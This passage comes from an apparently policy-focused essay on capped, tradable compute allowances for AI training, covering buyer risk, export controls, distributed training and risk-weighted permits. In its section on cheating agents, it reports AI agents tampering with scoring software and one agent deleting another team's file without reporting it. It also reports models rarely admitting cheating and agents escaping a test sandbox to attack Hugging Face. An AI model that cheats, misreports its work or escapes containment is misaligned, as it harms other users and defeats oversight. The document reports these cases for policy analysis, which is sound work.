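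Companies can currently rent out chips and buy more for themselves. The world's AI compute had grown to about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Under a fixed cap, Google could replace an allowance it sold to Anthropic only by buying one from someone else, so it would have a stronger reason to refuse Anthropic than it does today.

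## Why does it matter who the buyer is?

Google might refuse to sell Anthropic an allowance in order to keep a competitor small. A regulator might want to stop a sale because the same compute can do more harm in one buyer's hands than in another's, even if both would use it for runs of the same size.

The regulator of a carbon market can ignore what buyers make, because the harm from their emissions is separate from any harm their products do, even if those products are artillery shells. Most of the harm from compute, by contrast, would come from its product, the model, so it depends on who trains the model, who guards it and what they want it for.

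The formula for trading ratios between developers gave each developer a fixed weight, *b*, and we have mostly assumed that these weights are equal. If the weights differed but never changed, and harm were proportional to compute, a constant trading ratio would work as it did for the two factories. But *b* stands for several different things, and a developer can change most of them faster than a power station can move to a new location.

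### What the buyer changes

Developers differ most obviously in their safety practices, such as how thoroughly they test their models, how closely they monitor them, and whether they delay a release when something looks wrong. This care doesn't automatically put a developer at a disadvantage in the market. If value grows with the logarithm of compute, a developer that sets aside a tenth of its compute for safety work will still pay as much as before for another unit, for the same reason that efficiency made no difference to its bid.

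Delaying a release to test a model affects how much a developer will bid for compute. Suppose two developers can each sell a model for 12 months before it becomes obsolete, but the careful one spends three of those months testing it. The careful developer has a quarter less to gain, so if 14 units of compute were for sale, it would get six and the hasty developer eight, instead of seven each. If each unit of compute does one unit of harm at the careful developer and three at the hasty one, trading raises total harm from 28 to 30. But if customers pay 50% more per month for the tested model, the careful developer gets slightly more than half of the compute, and trading lowers total harm.

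Buyers also differ in how well they protect a model's weights, which are most of its parameters. The weights of a model with half a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies them gets the result of the training run without buying an allowance for it, and can train away the safeguards. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, and thought that stopping the most capable states would need far stronger security than companies had at the time. An allowance sold to a developer with poor security can therefore also benefit anyone able to steal the weights. Some buyers publish their weights, so anyone can download them.

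The buyer's purpose also matters because the same allowance could let a company train a model to design medicines or an army train one to attack power grids. The army's bid would not depend on what customers will pay. Asking buyers to declare a purpose would help only if someone later checked how they used the chips, because the same chips can switch between these uses.

Legal liability deters some buyers less than others. Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that a company has too little reason to be careful if it couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and removes a 1% chance of doing $20 billion of damage. A company that could pay the full $20 billion would save $200 million in expected compensation, so it would buy the safeguard. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so it would save only $10 million and wouldn't buy it. In this respect,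 large companies are safer buyers than small ones, although a big enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets. A state may escape liability altogether, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

The last difference is that compute gives its holder power over everyone else. A careful, secure and law-abiding company could still become dangerous if it held most of the world's research compute, because governments might be unable to resist it. No fixed value of *b* can represent this, because the buyer's power grows with each purchase.

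### Agents that cheat

The best public comparison of how models behave comes from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems. It measures how often agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the software that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

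In December 2026 the company launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of them, with some figures from Faisal's account.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
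| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't think greater ability alone explains it either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes its view that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability". The cheating rates AISI measured vary much less than those in Gray Swan's test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude Opus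 4.7, over 475 runs each. The narrower range isn't surprising, because these are older models tested on cybersecurity tasks, and they come from the two companies whose newer models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test.

Gray Swan's figures shouldn't be read as grades for companies. Google made both the model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and the one that cheated in 62.8%, so its grade would depend heavily on which model the regulator chose. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. A regulator that based Anthropic's weight on the older model would have been wrong by a factor of more than three one version later.

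The choice of test also matters. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, according to Faisal. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's later models cheat less than any other company's in Gray Swan's cheating test, but a regulator couldn't have learned from that test how well OpenAI contains the models it is still testing.

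Cheating rates also don't measure how well a developer guards its weights or whether it has military customers. A multiplier based on a buyer's safety record would have to assume that each developer has a stable level of risk. Cheating rates are poor evidence for that, although they are good evidence that developers' choices affect how models behave.

### Selling to a rival state

Suppose state A sells compute allowances to state B, and the deal leaves A $2 billion better off and B $5 billion better off. If these were carbon allowances, both would probably be content. The EU and Switzerland linked their carbon markets in 2020, and neither has much reason to worry about what the other will do with permission to emit an extra tonne.

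Rivals may see it differently. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states care about how much their partners gain as well as about their own gains:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *U* is how much a state values a deal, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. If *k* is 0.5, state A values the deal at $0.5 billion and accepts. If *k* is 1, A values the deal at minus $1 billion and refuses, even though it would have gained $2 billion.

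If money were the only concern, B could pay $1.5 billion more, and each would gain $3.5 billion. But the sale also leaves A with less compute. Suppose each state starts with 50 units and A sells 10. B then has one and a half times as much compute as A, whatever it paid. Under a cap, A could regain its position only by buying allowances, as Google would have to after a sale to Anthropic. B is unlikely to sell them back if it bought them to take the lead.

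How much this matters depends on what B can do with its lead. Robert Powell showed in 1991 that even a state that cares only about its own gains will refuse a profitable deal if its partner would gain more and could use the difference to attack it while losing little itself. A lead in compute might become a military advantage within months, whereas a lead in steel or cement takes years to become one, if it ever does. For example, B might use its compute to train a model that could break into the other side's military networks.

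Duncan Snidal objected, also in 1991, that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that turns down deals with one rival falls behind all the others that accept them. This objection is good for trade in general but weaker for frontier AI, where the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. The likely result is two markets with little or no trade between them, even if a treaty covered both. Companies would lose whatever savings that trade would have brought. A limit on what one state may hold could make some sales acceptable, but neither government would be likely to approve a sale that put the other ahead.

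### Export controls already sort buyers

The United States already restricts access to advanced AI chips through export licences, based partly on who the buyer is. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, could get chips almost freely, while those in China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none.

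Most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier, each with a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days.

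A country could double its cap by signing a technology security agreement with the United States, and orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the cap. Large cloud companies could apply for authorisation to build outside the national caps, but they could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. Countries could not sell the unused part of their caps to one another, so if Poland needed only half of its cap, India couldn't buy the rest.

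The caps never took effect. Technology companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the caps. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS formally removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, when a new rule came into force.

The new rule has no national quotas and focuses more on individual customers. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a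 Singaporean subsidiary.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is only about 760 H100s. Running all year at the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres. It also applies if a data centre gets its chips for a permitted customer and later provides that much compute to a restricted one.

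BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers these countries unusually likely to pass chips on. Buyers with a qualifying US headquarters are exempt. If an American company with such a headquarters and a Malaysian company ordered the same chips for the same street in Kuala Lumpur, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence.

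These rules show that a government can set conditions on who the buyer is, and how much checking that takes. Data centres and chip exporters have to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Johnson also describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. A compute market would have the same difficulty whenever the company named on an allowance was not the one using the chips.

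The controls sort buyers mainly by nationality, which has little to do with four of the five differences between buyers. The restrictions apply to a Chinese developer even if it is careful, but a careless American developer can buy chips at home without a licence. Sorting by nationality makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it would be a poor way to reduce accidents.

### Does it matter who builds it?

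Some people who want a treaty to halt frontier AI think it doesn't matter who buys the compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. They think the result would be the same whether a careful company, a reckless one or an army built it.

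MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives milder examples of developers getting behaviour they didn't intend. OpenAI trained a model using a scoring system meant to encourage a nerdy personality. The system happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning them far too often.

How much the buyer matters depends on how likely a careful developer is to lose control of the system. If a careful developer has a 1% chance of losing control and a careless one has a 5% chance, selling compute to the careless one multiplies the risk by five. If the chances are 95% and 99%, the choice of buyer hardly matters, and the regulator should concentrate on preventing the training run.

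Current evidence partly supports each side. Developers have clearly learned to make their models cheat less. But AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and even at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 runs. AISI also found that models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time when asked about it, so a developer can't rely on them to confess. We can't conclude from this evidence whether today's methods would work on a system much more capable than its makers.

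Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no developer could control a superintelligence it built, buyers could differ in whether they would start the fatal training run. A developer that would stop after a frightening test result is a safer holder of allowances than one that would carry on.

Another reason to care less about the buyer is that other developers soon catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates the three-month gap mentioned earlier by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, up from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

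Three months is probably too short an estimate for some purposes. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026.

If dangerous abilities spread this quickly, refusing to sell compute to a careless developer may delay misuse by only a few months. That delay could still help considerably if software companies used it to find and fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit. It would help less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment usually take longer to prepare.

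The models that catch up may also behave worse. According to Faisal, the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. The first developer's caution doesn't protect anyone if the second is careless, so a regulator that worried only about the largest buyer would miss this risk.

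The value of an AI lead to a rival state depends on how much it can do before the other catches up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of the tasks they could complete, and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If AI began to speed up its own development and task length doubled every month, the same 4.4-month lead would mean tasks about 21 times as long.

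## Can many small allowances add up to one large training run?

A regulator who worries about large or careless buyers might still let anyone buy a small allowance, such as one for 10²³ FLOP, which is far too little to train a frontier model. But a thousand of these allowances cover a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One buyer can collect them all and use them in a single data centre, or a thousand holders can keep their allowances and train one model together, each on its own chips.

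Some companies already have enough chips for a large training run, so they would need only to collect the allowances. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the first phase of Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster. At about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the figure implied by the earlier estimates for OpenAI, a full gigawatt would run about 900,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three days. But the regulator would have a record of each allowance purchase, so a limit on how many allowances one company may hold could stop it from collecting enough for such a run.

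If many holders train a model together, each surrenders its own allowances and none change hands, so a limit on sales or holdings has no effect. How much this matters depends on how well training works when the chips are far apart.

### The cost of training at separate sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and works out how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. They normally do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Short, very fast cables carry these results inside a data centre. Links between distant sites usually carry much less data per second, and every site has to wait for the slowest site.

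The amount of data sent between sites is a bigger problem than the delay from distance. A signal crosses 4,800 km of optical fibre in 24 milliseconds, but one full set of changes to a model with 671 billion 32-bit parameters is 2.7 terabytes. Each site has to send one set and receive another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this size, needs about 235,000 updates. The table applies that number to a site with a company internet connection of 10 gigabits per second.

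| Sites exchange changes | Bits per parameter | Total data per site | Time spent sending and receiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 32 | 1.26 million terabytes | 32 years |
| Every 500 steps | 32 | 2,500 terabytes | 23 days |
| Every 500 steps | 4 | 320 terabytes | 3 days |

On a home connection of 60 megabits per second, exchanging changes after every step would take about 5,000 years.

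Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the method of exchanging changes less often, called DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for many steps. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved. If *θ* stands for the shared parameters at the last exchange and *θ*₁ to *θ*ₘ for the parameters that the *m* sites have now reached, the average change is

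Δ = [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)] / *m*

The sites use Δ to update the shared model, then all resume training from the result. Each update also keeps some of the direction of earlier ones, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

The copies diverge between exchanges, so the sites waste some of their work. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. The exchanges can also slow training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* points out that they still involve a lot of data and that one slow or broken site can delay the rest. Newer methods compress the changes, send the model in pieces while training continues, or proceed without slow sites.

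### The largest runs so far

In 2024, the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, showed that the approach could work over the internet. Up to 14 sites took part, each with eight H100 chips. With 14 sites running, they trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging their changes to the model, so the chips were training 82% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and a blockchain-based system rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 at any one time. They trained for 20 minutes between data exchanges, which took only 70 seconds each because the participants compressed the data more than 146-fold. The table gives rough compute totals, calculated as six operations per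 parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Not given | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 at a time | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 5 | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 82% |

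Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B got 67% right and Llama 2 70B got 66%, though Llama 2 70B did better on several other tests. Finishing a large distributed run does not guarantee a useful model, since Consilience got only 24% right on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

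Parameter counts can make these projects look bigger than they are. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes 48 single chips in five US data centres that trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The developers split the model itself across the chips, so no participant had to hold all of it, but they stopped training after two days. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on 2 trillion tokens, a common rule of thumb for a model this large, would take about seven years. The company 0G advertises a method for models of 107 billion parameters, and Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters at four sites. Neither parameter count shows how much training took place.

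Participants don't always need data-centre hardware. The start-up Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across machines, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task. INTELLECT-2 used over 800 machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further in this way. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model, so a rule that counted only the updates would have missed 80% of the compute.

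### One company, many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects like these from large companies that link their own data centres. Distance is a much smaller obstacle for these companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a plan for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites across the eastern United States. With dedicated fibre, the sites could exchange model updates after every step, as in ordinary training. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

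Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power. Some are already reaching that limit. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link them across regions.

Google has also tried training over much slower connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that was trained across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The loss in quality was small, with models averaging 64.1% under the new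 method and 64.4% under ordinary training.

The new method lets each site continue when another fails. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With eight separate groups of chips, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips. The largest model in their main comparison had only 9 billion parameters, but they found the method did relatively better as models grew.

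Given these results, a limit on data centres would have little effect on a company with 20 linked sites unless it applied to all of them together.

### How close could internet runs get to the frontier?

Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

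Epoch AI thinks training runs that pool chips over the internet are unlikely to match frontier runs this decade, because the organisers would struggle to find enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size in late 2025.

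A limit written in FLOP stays fixed as the frontier advances, though. A run would need about 200 times Covenant-72B's compute to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At twentyfold growth a year, that would take less than two years. A network with Folding@home's peak computing power would not be enough for such a run, but one equivalent to Bitcoin's would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a much lower limit, banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². Covenant-72B used about half the compute needed to trigger that ban, so it would have needed approval.

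### What pooling does to a cap

Suppose eight developers each have one unit of compute, and the harm from a run is the square of its size. If they train separately, total harm is 8. If one of them buys all the allowances and trains in a single data centre, harm is 64. If all eight keep their allowances and train one model together across their separate sites, they lose some efficiency to distance. Using Epoch AI's estimate of that loss, the model is as capable as one from a run of about 5.3 units, so harm is about 28. This is less than half the harm of the run in a single data centre, but three and a half times the harm of the eight separate runs.

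Eight holders would each surrender one allowance whether they did a joint run or separate ones, so the regulator's records would look the same. Neither case would exceed the aggregate cap or a limit of one unit per holder. To tell the cases apart, the regulator would have to know which model the compute went into and who would get to use it.

The same information would also prevent needless restrictions. A cloud company might have large holdings only because it holds allowances for thousands of customers who each train a small model of their own.

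### What counts as one run?

Existing laws add up the compute used in several stages of training. California's SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and they treat anything the same provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model.

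If a different company modifies the model, the guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is reasonable for assigning legal duties, since a small firm shouldn't have to answer for an entire giant model after a minor adjustment, but it would be a poor way to limit a model's size. If five companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, none would exceed the threshold, but the model would end up with two and a half times the original compute. A limit on runs would need to count all the compute used to train a model, including compute added by previous companies.

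Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, proposes the broadest count. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, he includes every computation where a different result could have changed the model's output. If another AI model supplied any of the training input, the compute behind that model counts too, unless a person significantly changed that input.

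The table applies this count to three invented models. Merging means combining the parameters of existing models, for example by averaging them. Aguirre gives no example of merging, but the definition seems to cover it. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.

| How the developer made the model | FLOP in the last step | FLOP under Aguirre's count |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a 9 × 10²⁵ model with 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
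| Merged two models that each took 6 × 10²⁵ | Almost none | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Trained with 10²⁵ on the outputs of a 9 × 10²⁵ model, which took 5 × 10²⁴ to generate | 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |

All three would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, although no single step would. If both merged models had started from the same base model, its training compute would count only once. With 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the base and 10²⁵ of extra training for each model, the total would be 7 × 10²⁵.

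Aguirre's count makes most sense for fine-tuning, where the new model keeps nearly everything the old one learned. It can greatly overstate the importance of a distilled model. A student's toy model, trained on a few thousand answers from a frontier model, would be counted as using more compute than the frontier model itself. Because so much text on the internet now comes from AI, a strict reading might even cover models whose developers never meant to use another model's outputs.

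The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was less sweeping. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At the H100 price assumed earlier, $5 million would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This threshold would exempt the student but not a company that distilled a frontier model on a large scale.

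Aguirre does not count trial runs that people looked at and discarded. This exclusion is generous because much of a developer's research compute goes into experiments. It may cover fewer trials over time. If an AI system chose which trials to keep, its choice would be one of the computations behind the final model, and the trials would presumably count.

A market would have to count compute separately for the aggregate cap and for a limit on the size of each run. For the cap, each operation should count once, when someone performs it. Otherwise, a developer would have to surrender allowances for compute that another developer had already covered. For the limit on run size, the same operation should count towards every model that benefits from it. If ten companies fine-tune one large model, the compute used to train that model counts towards all ten of their runs, so the sizes of all the runs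 would add up to much more than the total compute used.

Even with these rules, it can be hard to say when a training run ends. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers change their models almost weekly, and that future models may never stop learning. Any such model would eventually reach the limit if its compute count never reset, but resetting the count with each version would miss most of the compute used to build it. Ball would therefore regulate the company, including all its models and its internal practices. This works well for a developer like Anthropic, but it is harder to apply to Covenant-72B, which had dozens of contributors who belonged to no single company.

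### When do several holders count as one?

The simplest test is ownership. California's carbon market applies one holding limit to a whole group of companies if one of them owns more than half of each of the others. US financial sanctions go a little further by adding up the stakes of different owners, so they cover a company if two sanctioned people each own 25% of it.

A 50% ownership threshold would miss some of the closest relationships in AI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported earlier that year. A 50% threshold would treat all four companies as separate holders, while a 10% threshold would count each pair as one. On Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 60% more than OpenAI.

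The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission limits how large a position one trader may take in some commodities. It generally counts two traders' positions together if one owns at least 10% of the other, but they can get an exemption if they make their trading decisions separately. Under a similar rule for compute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic might qualify for an exemption, since they compete with each other and train their own models. A regulator would have to examine what they share, such as training methods or early access to models, as well as ownership.

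The commission also counts traders as one if they act under an agreement, even an unspoken one. For compute, this part of the rule is more useful than the ownership test. The contributors to Covenant-72B all knew which model they were training, but they didn't need to own shares in one another to train it together. A compute market could treat everyone who contributes to a run as a single holder for that run and as separate holders for everything else.

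Two developers shouldn't count as connected just because they rent chips from the same supplier. Otherwise, OpenAI and a small start-up would count as one developer because both were customers of Microsoft. Governments are harder to classify. If a state can order any developer on its territory to train a model for it, a treaty might have to treat all of them as connected to the state.

Someone would also have to be responsible for a joint run. For Covenant-72B, the organisers chose the model and the data, and their software selected up to 20 contributions in each round. They could therefore have added up the compute and surrendered allowances for the whole run. It would be harder to decide whose holdings should include the finished model, because the organisers published it under a licence that lets anyone use it.

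## Could allowances weighted by risk repair the market?

A regulator could require more allowances for riskier runs if it knew which run the compute was used for and who was responsible for that run. Joel Christoph proposed a version of this in the February 2026 World Economic Forum article on carbon markets, which carries a notice that the views are the author's alone.

Under Christoph's plan, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It caps the total compute for those runs over some period, and developers trade permits under the cap. Independent evaluations help set each developer's risk weight, which multiplies the number of permits it needs per unit of compute. Developers with stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse need fewer permits. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make cheating cost more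 than complying.

The main attraction is that developers would save money by being safer. Christoph also argues that compute is easier to verify than a model's abilities, since cloud companies already meter it, and that auction revenue could pay for auditors in countries that lack them. Christoph admits that compute is not the same as harm, that high-stakes runs would be hard to define, and that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds, and also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring to watch private companies.

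### Two developers, two weights

Suppose two developers would each get 6 ln(*c*) billion dollars of value from *c* units of compute, and the regulator auctions 12 allowances. One developer has a weight of 1, and the other has a weight of 2 because it does twice as much harm per unit.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute if the regulator ignores risk | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Harm if the regulator ignores risk | 6 | 12 | 18 |
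| Allowances surrendered under the weights | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Compute under the weights | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Harm under the weights | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An allowance costs $1 billion in both cases, so each developer spends $6 billion, but the riskier one gets half as much compute. If it lowered its risk weight to 1, it would get three more units for the same money, worth about $4.2 billion. This gives it a strong incentive to become safer, but it would gain just as much by only appearing safer.

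The weights also make the cap a limit on weighted compute rather than total compute. Total compute falls from 12 units to nine in this example, but it could also rise, because Christoph's multiplier can go down as well as up. If both developers earned a weight of 0.5, the same 12 allowances would cover 24 units. To limit total compute as well, a regulator would need a separate cap on it or a rule that no weight can fall below 1.

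### Weights that rise with size

So far, each developer has one weight for all its compute, much as a factory's trading ratio covered all its emissions. A developer with a weight of 1 could still buy all 12 allowances and use them for a single run.

To account for a run's size, the weight per unit has to rise as the run grows. If a run of *c* units causes harm of *cᵃ*, the regulator can set the weight at *cᵃ⁻¹* per unit, so that the run needs *cᵃ* allowances. In theory, this repairs the market completely, because the number of allowances surrendered equals the total harm and the cap therefore limits harm directly.

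| Exponent *a* | Weight per unit in a ten-unit run | Allowances for a ten-unit run | Largest run that ten allowances cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 units |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 3.2 units |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.8 units |
| 10 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 1.3 units |

The more harm depends on the largest run alone, the higher the exponent and the less the weight works like a price. At an exponent of 10, no one could realistically afford a run much above one unit, while small runs would be almost free. Ten allowances would cover more than 10,000 runs of half a unit each, so the market would barely limit energy use or anything else that rises with total compute.

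Steep weights also make errors and misreporting more serious. If the regulator thinks the exponent is 2 when it is really 4, ten allowances will cover a 3.2-unit run that does 100 units of harm instead of ten. At an exponent of 4, a developer that reported a ten-unit run as ten one-unit runs would need only ten allowances instead of 10,000.

Christoph doesn't specify how the multiplier should change with size. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives a formula for a similar score, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

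score = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. Mehta would use the score to decide how much testing, isolation and auditing a model needs inside the company that built it, and doesn't propose trading. But if a regulator used the score to set permit requirements, it would amount to an exponent of 1, because two models, each with half the compute of a larger model and the same autonomy and reach, would together score the same as the larger one.

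*A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry so far. The scale therefore moves with the frontier, which Mehta considers an advantage. In a permit market it would be a flaw, because nobody would need additional permits if every model became twice as autonomous.

### When costs are uncertain

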